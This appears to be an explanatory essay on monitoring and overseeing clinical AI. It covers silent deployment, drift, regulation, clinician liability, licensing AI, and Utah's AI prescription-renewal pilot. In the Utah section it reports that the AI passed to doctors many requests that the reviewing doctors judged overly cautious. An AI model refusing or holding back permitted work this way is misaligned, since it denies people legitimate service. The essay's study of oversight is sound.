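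Silent deployment avoids this problem by running the system on current patients while hiding its output from the people treating them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes such an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service. The team used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

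During silent deployment, staff take the same measurements as in local testing and also check whether the inputs arrive in time. For an LLM, reviewers can count invented and missing details in drafts that clinicians never see. Poursoltan and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model, changing its threshold or delaying the launch if it performs poorly, generates too many alerts or works much worse for some groups. Staff can't measure automation bias at this stage because clinicians don't see the output.

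Hospitals have little guidance on how to run these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found researchers vary hugely in how they conduct the trials and what they measure.

### Subgroup audits and planted cases

In a subgroup audit, staff compare error rates by characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity, language, hospital site or scanner. They might investigate whenever a group's error rate exceeds the overall rate by more than chance would explain. An audit by site or scanner can also expose shortcuts like those the pneumonia networks learned. Hospitals need to repeat these audits, because stable overall results can hide a decline in one group, as *TRIAGE* warns.

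Wong and colleagues audited the new sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major departures from that pattern. But some groups were small. At MetroHealth, for example, only 30 of the patients with sepsis were Asian. If a model detected 18 of 30 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 40% to 75%. Hospitals can get more precise estimates by combining their results, and the four health systems did this without sharing patient data.

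Hospitals can plant test cases with known answers instead of waiting for rare patients. A hospital could run 50 old records of spinal abscesses through a system in an afternoon and investigate if it missed even one. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for testing with deliberately difficult inputs before live use, such as scans distorted by metal or showing anatomy that was absent from the training data.

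Running the same cases every month can also reveal unannounced changes to a model. An image model's scores should stay identical unless the model has changed. An LLM's answers can vary between runs, so staff would have to run each case several times and compare the error rates from month to month. All these tests can reveal only faults that somebody thought to look for.

### Drift alarms and updates

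A system can get worse after launch even if nobody changes it. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Their weights and thresholds stayed the same throughout.

| What the system predicts | AUC before launch, in months 1–6, and later | Calibration slope before launch, in months 1–6, and later |
|---|---|---|
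| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| A bad outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread out as much as the actual risks. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. In the intensive care and sepsis systems, the slope fell noticeably in the first six months while the AUC hardly changed. The AUC measures only how well a system ranks patients by risk, so it can stay the same when the predicted risks become wrong. By the later period, when the sepsis system predicted a 50% risk, the actual risk was about 40%.

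Worse calibration was more strongly linked to an increase in missing or late inputs than to changes in the patient population. In the intensive care and sepsis systems, the missing inputs were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished documentation. Software can detect a missing input immediately, but staff had to wait one to three days to learn whether a patient went to intensive care, and two to eight weeks for a confirmed outpatient diagnosis.

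Staff can therefore set alarms for changes in missing inputs, delays, the number of alerts and the spread of scores. For example, if the share of patients without a blood result rose from its usual 5% to 10%, staff could check the connection to the laboratory the same day and test the system's calibration once outcomes were known. Kopanitsa's study covers only four systems and does not prove that missing inputs caused the decline.

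Hospitals also need to retest a system when someone changes it deliberately. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a retest after changes to a model, its prompts, its knowledge sources or its interface. Staff can run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine every answer that changed. Suppose the new version corrects 50 errors but makes 30 new ones. It makes 20 fewer errors overall, but a hospital might still delay the update if any of the 30 could seriously harm a patient.

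### When the AI changes the outcome

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating. Nurses respond to its alerts and prevent half of the 40 expected cases. Because the alerts worked, only 20% of the patients deteriorate, and the model looks badly calibrated in the records. If the developer retrains it on these records, the new version may rate similar patients as safe, as the pneumonia model did with asthma patients.

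Something like this may have contributed to the decline Kopanitsa measured. The slope fell most in the intensive care and sepsis systems, which placed patients on a list for the ward team or sent staff an alert. Patients these systems rated as high-risk also did better than predicted, as one would expect if staff had treated them successfully. Missing inputs may still be the main cause, but we can't tell from the calibration figures alone.

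Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if their organ function had worsened and clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore help confirm its own prediction. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model launched, which is evidence against a large effect, although the old model had already been generating alerts. The definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis went untreated, so it can't reveal cases that both the model and the clinicians missed.

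The most reliable way to learn whether alerts help is to show them for a random selection of patients and compare outcomes. If that is unacceptable, Poursoltan and colleagues mention other designs, such as comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the threshold is 0.30, patients who score 0.29 are much like those who score 0.31, but only those who score 0.31 trigger alerts. A sharp difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alerts. This comparison provides little information about patients whose scores are far from the threshold.

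### Incident reports and switching the system off

Incident reports can reveal faults that no planned test covers. Each report should record the system's version, input and output, so that someone can group similar cases. A single serious injury, or several similar reports in a month, might trigger an investigation. But *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers such reports insufficient on their own, because staff report few problems with medical devices. It suggests that radiologists also re-read a random sample of the X-rays the AI cleared.

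Angioni and Di Bello (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence as a cognitive intervention*, propose recording cases in which AI harmed a doctor's reasoning, even when its output was correct. In their example, a patient has unusual chest pain, and the AI's answer concentrates on acid reflux and anxiety. The doctor still considers a heart problem possible but postpones the heart tracing. The response would depend on severity. A lapse that the doctor quickly corrects would lead to feedback, and a whole team's dependence on the system would lead to restrictions on it. To detect such harm, software would take a random sample of cases and ask for the doctor's own diagnosis before showing the AI's. The scheme has not yet been validated.

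Monitoring protects patients only if somebody can act on the results. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends making someone responsible for monitoring and setting "stop rules". For example, a hospital might suspend a sepsis model if its sensitivity fell clearly below an agreed minimum. For a less serious fault, the hospital could stop using the model for one group of patients or return to having a clinician review every output.

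Switching a system off also requires a way to work without it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals depended on them for patient care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found few studies that showed how healthcare organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

### How many hospitals monitor their AI?

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 79% of those using predictive AI, such as risk scores, said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch. Only 58% said they did so for all or most of their models, and 18% of hospitals did not know whether they did so at all. The answers were self-reported, and about half of the invited hospitals did not respond.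 Hospitals could also answer yes whether they read one summary a year or checked their models' calibration every week.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was AI scribes. The monitoring figures from 2024 do not cover these tools.

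Testing before launch seems common but uneven. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports on interviews with 25 health system executives in 2026. Twenty-three of their 25 organisations evaluated outside companies' AI before using it, but only 11 had a data platform or similar environment for testing it. Some relied on limited pilots.

*Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) reports that local evaluation was more common in hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger groups. The researchers it cites suggest that other hospitals may skip thorough evaluation because of its cost, a lack of technical skill or the absence of a financial incentive.

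A sample of 6,000 X-rays that an AI system has cleared has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a 1-in-2,000 fault. Re-reading them at two minutes each would take a radiologist 200 hours, and a small hospital might need years to collect that many. Several hospitals could share the work if they used the same version of the system. This is harder with models that each hospital adjusts to its own patients, like Epic's second sepsis model. Local adjustment may make it less likely that one fault affects every hospital, but it also makes a test at one hospital weaker evidence about the model at another.

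## Who is made responsible for checking, and can they do it?

A doctor treating one patient can't see an AI fault that appears only across thousands of patients, yet may have to answer for the harm it causes. The rules on checking AI vary more than Toro-Tobon and colleagues suggest. They write that US regulators, the European Union (EU) and the World Health Organization (WHO) all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. But in the United States, software can be exempt from regulation if clinicians are able to review it. EU law will require developers to make oversight possible and hospitals to assign people to it, and the WHO has published ethical principles.

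### US rules: review as a reason not to regulate

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, excludes some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January, explains which software qualifies. It must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
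2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

These conditions separate tools that may look similar to a doctor. Software that lists possible diagnoses from the breathless woman's symptoms and blood results could be exempt, but software that also analyses her X-ray is a device. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device, according to the FDA presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). One reason is that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm.

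Under the fourth condition, the clinician's check replaces the regulator's. If the clinician can't do it, an exempt tool may reach patients without any effective check. FDA therefore recommends that developers give clinicians the information they need to review the tool's output. In one example, software uses practice guidelines to list treatments for kidney failure. The developer names the guidelines, and the software shows how the patient meets their criteria and whether any expected information was missing. FDA assumes in this example that the doctor has "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines. It says developers may sometimes need to test whether their design allows independent review, but its recommendations for this condition do not include measuring how many errors clinicians catch.

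A doctor can review the kidney software by following the same steps from guideline to patient, but an LLM's answer often has no such steps to retrace. For software based on machine learning, FDA recommends a plain-language summary of the method, the data and the validation results. A doctor could learn from these how often the model was right about other patients, but not why it suggested pneumonia for this one. FDA also believes it helps to show how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, but an LLM's written explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.

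The third condition also depends on a questionable assumption. The FDA treats a list of options as support and a single specific diagnosis as a directive, though it does not intend to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. But in the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4 much more often when it was first in a list of five than when it appeared alone.

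FDA acknowledges automation bias and notes that it increases when people have to act urgently. It cites only one source on the subject, a 2004 aerospace conference paper. AHRQ warns that vigilance can also fall during unhurried work if errors are rare. Excluding urgent decisions therefore removes only part of the problem.

### The EU's AI Act and the WHO's principles

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Most AI medical devices fall into this category because an independent body has to assess them before sale, according to *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The classification depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, so a general-purpose LLM may not count as high-risk.

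According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the aim, which is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights".

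Article 14 does not require a doctor to approve every output. Shojaei and colleagues apply it to their semi-autonomous prostate scan, in which negative results become final without a radiologist's review if the AI is confident in them. On their reading, users must be able to override the AI and send a case to a radiologist, and the hospital needs stricter local monitoring.

The Act assumes that people can judge an AI system's output if the system is suitably designed and they are aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on developers does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. Awareness may not help much anyway, since most participants in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments noticed that the AI made errors and still accepted many of them.

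Article 26 separately requires hospitals to ensure that overseers have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). The list does not mention time, although "support" could be read to include it. Breaches of the duties for high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In an EU-commissioned study, only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for their obligations under the Act.

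These duties do not yet apply to AI medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published in July 2026, postponed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes substantially, as the law firm Cobalt points out. A hospital could therefore install an image model in 2027 and use it for years without these requirements applying.

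Shojaei and colleagues note that the EU's medical device regulation contains no specific requirement for human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight, may never fully apply to medical devices. Taylor Wessing reports that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists human autonomy, transparency, accountability, inclusiveness and safety among the WHO's principles for healthcare AI, which are ethical guidance, not law. Toro-Tobon and colleagues understand the WHO to recommend that clinicians also approve each output. Transparency would then have to include giving clinicians enough information to judge each output, which an image model's score and heat map often do not provide.

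### Three criticisms from 2026

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *The BMJ* that clinician review transfers responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. If an AI flags a thyroid nodule that the doctor thinks is a harmless cyst, accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and potentially harmful treatment. To override it, the doctor has to reassure the patient, document the decision and justify not taking a biopsy. If the AI was right, the patient has suffered a delay and the doctor may be liable for it. The doctor has less to explain after following the AI than after overriding it, even when overriding is better for the patient.

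Abulibdeh and colleagues argue more broadly in *The Lancet* that human review works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection (summarised by Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, in *Who's really in the loop?*). They give three reasons. AI can amplify existing inequalities on a much larger scale than one doctor could. A single reviewer whom the system treats as neutral may miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. Clinicians' working conditions also prevent them from questioning AI output properly.

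As an example of the second reason, a model might work well for women overall and for older patients overall but badly for older women from one ethnic minority. One doctor would see too few of these patients to notice the pattern.

Abulibdeh and colleagues add that many clinicians in poorer countries have very many patients and little time or equipment. Requiring a person to be continuously available is unrealistic there and could increase risk, for example if patients have to wait for a busy reviewer.

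Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, writing in *npj Digital Medicine*, are more optimistic about the clinician's judgement. As Duke Health's *Comment* explains, they argue that it can protect patients if the clinician has four things:

- knowledge of the system
- time to assess its outputs
- authority to challenge its recommendations
- the practical ability to intervene

In the thyroid clinic, the doctor would need to know how often the AI mistakes cysts for cancer and have time to scan the nodule again. She would also need permission to reject the flag without a senior colleague's approval, and a way to stop a biopsy that the software has already booked. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to provide for these conditions from when they buy a system until they retire it.

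The four conditions help identify why a review fails, but meeting them may not be enough. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had AI training and were free to ignore ChatGPT's recommendations, but flawed recommendations still misled them. Knowing where ChatGPT tended to fail might have helped them more than a general course.

The three papers also suggest different remedies. Van de Sande and colleagues keep the clinician's judgement as a safeguard and ask hospitals to support it. Abulibdeh and colleagues would transfer legal liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use AI, let communities suspend harmful systems, and treat AI as one contributor to a clinical discussion. Toro-Tobon and colleagues' complaint about developers implies that developers should take back some responsibility. Better conditions might prevent the thyroid doctor from overriding a correct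 flag, but only a change in liability would alter who pays for the mistake.

### Blame for following and for overriding

According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, Patil and two colleagues argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that organisations expect doctors to rely on AI to reduce errors while making them responsible for deciding when to override it. A doctor can therefore be at fault for following wrong advice or for rejecting correct advice. In Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors*, Patil complains that doctors have to "flawlessly interpret technology even its creators can't fully explain".

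Patil and colleagues cite research in which people consistently considered doctors more liable for harm involving AI than hospitals, AI companies or regulators. These are opinions rather than court verdicts, though jurors may share them.

Fear of blame can change a doctor's decision even if the doctor judges the AI's output correctly. Suppose a missed thyroid cancer does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy. If the chance of cancer is *q*, a biopsy is worthwhile when

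10*q* > 1 − *q*

which means when *q* is above about 9%. A doctor who fears a lawsuit might treat a missed cancer as 20 times as bad, which lowers the threshold to about 5%. A patient with a 7% chance of cancer would then have a biopsy that, on average, does more harm than good. In the model of review, *d* falls because the doctor recognises a probable false alarm but acts on it anyway. These numbers are invented, and fear of liability for following bad advice could push the other way.

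An earlier analysis in *JAMA* by the law professor Nicholson Price and colleagues, reported by the trade news site HealthExec, identified two situations in which doctors are most exposed to malpractice claims. In the first, the AI recommends established care, but the doctor rejects it to try something more personalised and the patient is harmed. In the second, the AI recommends a non-standard treatment and the doctor follows it with a bad result. In both cases, the doctor has departed from the standard of care, meaning good and accepted medical practice.

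By this reasoning, doctors can lower their legal risk by following the AI when it recommends standard care and rejecting it when it does not. But a doctor who follows this rule will never benefit from AI advice that is better than standard care. The rule also doesn't help with the thyroid nodule, because standard care depends on whether the nodule is a cyst, which is what the doctor and the AI disagree about.

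The standard of care can change. Price and colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence for departing from standard care well before holding doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard may come to include the use of AI. A doctor who ignored an alert might then have to explain why, even if the alert contradicted their own reading of the scan.

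The doctor's responsibility is clearer for AI-drafted notes. Physician's Weekly's *Understanding AI's Potential Impact on Clinician Liability* advises that a doctor who issues a note under their own name is fully liable for its content, just as they would be with a human scribe. If the software lists a blood test that nobody ordered, the doctor is responsible for the mistake.

Court decisions give little guidance on how judges would divide the blame. An analysis of court cases about software errors, quoted on the blog Ethical Psychology, describes the signals from case law as "somewhat faint", so its advice on managing the risk also draws on the features of AI tools that raise or lower it. Warnings that doctors will bear most of the liability are forecasts based on general principles of negligence, and courts could still place more of it on hospitals or developers.

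Patil and colleagues propose that hospitals give doctors checklists for assessing AI outputs, track patients' outcomes to find where the AI works badly, and share the results. They also suggest that doctors practise on simulated cases, where mistakes harm nobody. These measures could improve doctors' decisions, but unlike Abulibdeh and colleagues' proposal, they do not by themselves shift legal liability.

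### What a clinician contributes besides catching errors

Defenders of clinician review point out that medical decisions involve more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee AI. The survey does not show how well endoscopists would catch the AI's errors.

A clinician can supply information that the software did not receive. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, describes an AI system for prostate scans whose assessments radiologists can confirm, change or reject using other information about the patient. It also cites Bakken's argument that clinical decisions need human involvement because they depend on the patient's circumstances and raise ethical questions. The breathless woman might live alone, for instance, or prefer a small extra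 risk at home to a week in hospital. An LLM could ask about these things, but somebody still has to decide with her which risks she accepts.

*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients should be able to decline AI where possible, question its recommendation and ask for human review. It adds that a right to refuse means little without a reasonable alternative. If the only clinic in an area has replaced its second radiologist with AI, a woman who declines the AI may have no comparable service.

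According to *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, patients should be able to find out who is responsible for an important decision, learn the reasons for it, and obtain a remedy if it causes avoidable harm. An account of forthcoming work from Bar-Ilan University adds that patients are often anxious, confused or dependent on professional judgement, so notice and a formal choice do not protect them enough.

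These are good reasons to keep a clinician involved, but they do not show that the clinician can find the machine's mistakes. A doctor can explain a diagnosis kindly, respect the patient's wishes and still miss that the model relied on a side marker. Clinicians can also be answerable to a patient without bearing all the blame. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes making developers responsible for stating a system's limits and validating updates, and hospitals responsible for local testing, training and monitoring. Clinicians would remain responsible for interpreting the output for each patient. This division matches what each group can observe, since an endoscopist can't inspect the training data or detect a gradual decline in the system's performance across a whole hospital.

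### Limited roles and AI that works without constant review

*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) argues that current oversight leaves too much to clinicians who are poorly prepared for it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price describes regulators as one layer of oversight and local testing by hospitals as another. The FDA leaves some of the judgement to clinicians, and so do hospitals that lack the staff or expertise to test AI. Patients at poorly funded hospitals may therefore depend most on a doctor's check, even though doctors there probably have the least time to do it.

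In the short term, Price proposes giving clinicians clear, limited roles. In an interview with Michigan Law, he distinguishes explaining a result with empathy from checking that it is accurate, and says that hospitals should specify which they expect. For example, the doctor who saw the breathless woman could be responsible for confirming her symptoms and agreeing a plan with her, and the hospital for knowing whether its pneumonia model had become less accurate. Price also wants training for clinicians and long-term monitoring of the clinician and the AI together. This monitoring would show how many outputs remain wrong after review, which can't be determined from the AI's accuracy alone.

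In the longer term, Price wants developers and regulators to test whether some AI tools can work safely without constant expert review. His main argument is access to care, because a tool that does an ophthalmologist's job adds little in a town without one if an ophthalmologist must check every answer. The FDA has already authorised one such tool, IDx-DR, for the narrow task of detecting diabetic eye disease. Price would have developers evaluate products with minimal clinician oversight, in the kinds of settings where people might use them. After launch, experts would spot-check random samples.

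Such a test would measure the AI's performance without a careful specialist, who can make a weak system look safe in a trial but may be absent later. It would also avoid holding a doctor responsible for a check that nobody expects them to perform. But if no clinician reviews individual outputs, the spot-checks matter much more, and samples of a practical size can miss rare faults.

Those faults may not be found in other ways either. In a later article, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price warns that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. Someone might report an obvious injury to the FDA, but worse performance in one group of patients usually falls outside routine reporting. Even a hospital that discovers such a problem has no obvious way to warn others that use the same system.

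## Should AI be held to the same standard as a doctor?

Price's proposal leaves open how well an AI tool must perform before it can work without constant expert review. One answer is to license AI much as states license doctors. Another is to require only that patients do at least as well as they would with a doctor, regardless of how the system reaches its output. Some philosophers object to treating AI and doctors alike, because an AI system that disagrees with a doctor does not have the standing of a colleague. Each position rests on assumptions that evidence could support or undermine.

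### A licence for software

In *NEJM AI* in 2024, David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel suggested regulating generative AI more like a clinician than a device. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, set out what a licence might involve. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarises their reasoning that the FDA's device rules work best for a narrow tool from one manufacturer, whereas one company may build a generative model, another may train it further, and others may add plug-ins, leaving nobody clearly accountable.

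| | Doctor | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | Degree, national exams, supervised training | Tests of each skill, then a supervised pilot at an accredited health system |
| Scope | Approved services | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy |
| In each hospital | Hospital grants and can suspend privileges | Hospital committee does the same and can switch the model off |
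| Afterwards | Continuing education, periodic tests | Updated tests every year, reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | Fine, retraining, loss of licence | Probation, compulsory fixes, loss of licence |

Liability would depend on the AI system's autonomy. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for a system with a restricted licence or a riskier task, and the developer would be liable for one that acts more independently.

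The editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* warns that it will be hard to define who is responsible and to give regulators enough expertise. A licensing law could also protect AI from regulators. The *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, an American advocacy group, compares AI to nurse practitioners and physician assistants but would require a super-majority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do.

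### What does an examination show?

Doctors are licensed on the assumption that those who do well in the exam and the supervised period will do well with later patients. The exam covers a tiny part of what a doctor will meet, but it is still informative because doctors acquire their skills in roughly the same order and supervised practice tests much of what the exam leaves out. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that reasoning tests for AI resemble licensing exams in that they isolate complex reasoning and do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

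LLMs' abilities are less predictable than doctors', as GPT-6 Astra's missed pancreatic cancers showed, so passing an exam is good evidence only about the kinds of case it included. A model can take a much longer exam than a doctor can, though. A board could test it on 100 cases of each of 200 diseases. Even then, a model that made no errors on a disease could still have a true error rate of up to about 3% for it. The board would also have to keep the cases secret, or developers could train their models on them.

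Under an annual test, a model updated soon after its exam could be used to treat patients for most of a year before anyone re-examined it. A board could instead license one version and require a new exam for the next. Repeating a written exam is fairly cheap for software, but repeating the supervised pilot costs more because it needs new patients and doctors' time.

### Utah's prescription pilot

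Utah has started with supervised practice instead of a licensing exam. In January 2026, the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use AI to renew prescriptions. The program covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). State and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

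A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, but it is allowed to renew apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding.

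Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

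The pilot is designed to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, much as a trainee moves from direct to indirect supervision. It was still in phase one about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% to a doctor, who judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious. The AI and the first doctor therefore differed on about 15% of all requests, more often because the doctor found the AI too cautious than because the doctor found it too ready to approve. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Utah's office welcomed the caution. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the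 company could "tune the system" to approve more.

A second doctor reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information before agreeing to a renewal. At least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, but the second review could only raise that figure. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about a symptom. The state has since begun an independent review.

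The phases are also small. A group of 250 patients spread over 192 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 1,250 patients, with one renewal each, the true rate could still be about 1 in 400. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 renewals with no dangerous ones. If a fault affected five of 10,000 renewals in phase three, a 10% sample would have a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and a 5% sample would have a 23% chance.

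The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores. Doctronic plans regular updates, but the agreement does not require it to repeat a phase after an update. Utah can change or cancel the pilot at any time. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after approval with less scrutiny than at the start.

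Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the programme. The board had learned of the agreement only after the state made it, and argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot already meets the standard of care because a doctor reviews every decision. That argument defends phase one but doesn't help show that phase three would be safe.

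The state also had to decide which kind of doctor to compare the AI with. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should need access to the patient's existing medical record, and weighs the benefits of access against the information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. Some clinicians renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. An AI system could match that practice and still do much worse than a careful doctor with the full record.

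The comparison with a licensed doctor is weakest when something goes wrong. Utah's licensing division agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being named as the prescriber on a prescription the AI renewed, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Patients can still sue Doctronic, and the company has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Mello thinks the contract is unclear about the company's accountability for injuries.

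Utah has nevertheless extended the approach. In October 2026 it announced three more pilots, including one in which AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A first prescription is a harder test than a renewal, because no doctor has already chosen the drug. Another pilot covers exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, which physical therapists will review at first (Holland & Knight, 2026, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*).

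### The same results, whatever the process

Licensing borrows the way society checks doctors. A simpler standard would ignore the process and compare results.

The philosopher Alex John London defended a version of this view in 2019. He pointed out that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers worked out its mechanism, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood in bipolar disorder. London argued that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, verifying that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it works.

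In a related argument the same year, John Zerilli and colleagues said that demanding full transparency may hold algorithms to a standard no person meets, because people can't observe most of the processes behind their own decisions. The shoppers who misreported why they chose a pair of stockings are an example. On this view, a hospital that accepts a doctor's brief explanation shouldn't reject an AI system merely because nobody can trace its calculation.

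The comparison with lithium has limits because drug trials measure whether patients get better, while many tests of AI measure only whether its predictions are right. London's argument supports relying on an unexplained system only for tested uses, so the pneumonia model's accuracy in predicting deaths would not justify using it to decide whom to send home. Lithium tablets also have the same ingredients in every hospital, whereas an image model can fail with a different scanner or different patients, and an update can change the model itself.

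In a 2022 reply to the double-standard argument, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that some situations justify demanding more transparency from an algorithm than from a person. The shortcut experiments suggest one practical reason to agree, because developers could not have learned from an error rate alone that the COVID-19 networks relied on side markers. This is a reason to let researchers investigate a system, but it does not show that every output needs an explanation for the doctor who receives it.

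Judging AI by its results requires tests that measure what happens to patients, in the setting and with the version that a hospital will use. Without such tests, an explanation of the system's output may be one of the few ways to notice that it works for the wrong reason.

### Would adding a doctor make care worse?

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and three co-authors go further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 *JAMA* article. They argue that LLMs already rival or outperform doctors at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, following treatment guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, they say, a doctor who corrects its work will probably make it worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some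 of these tasks by 2030.

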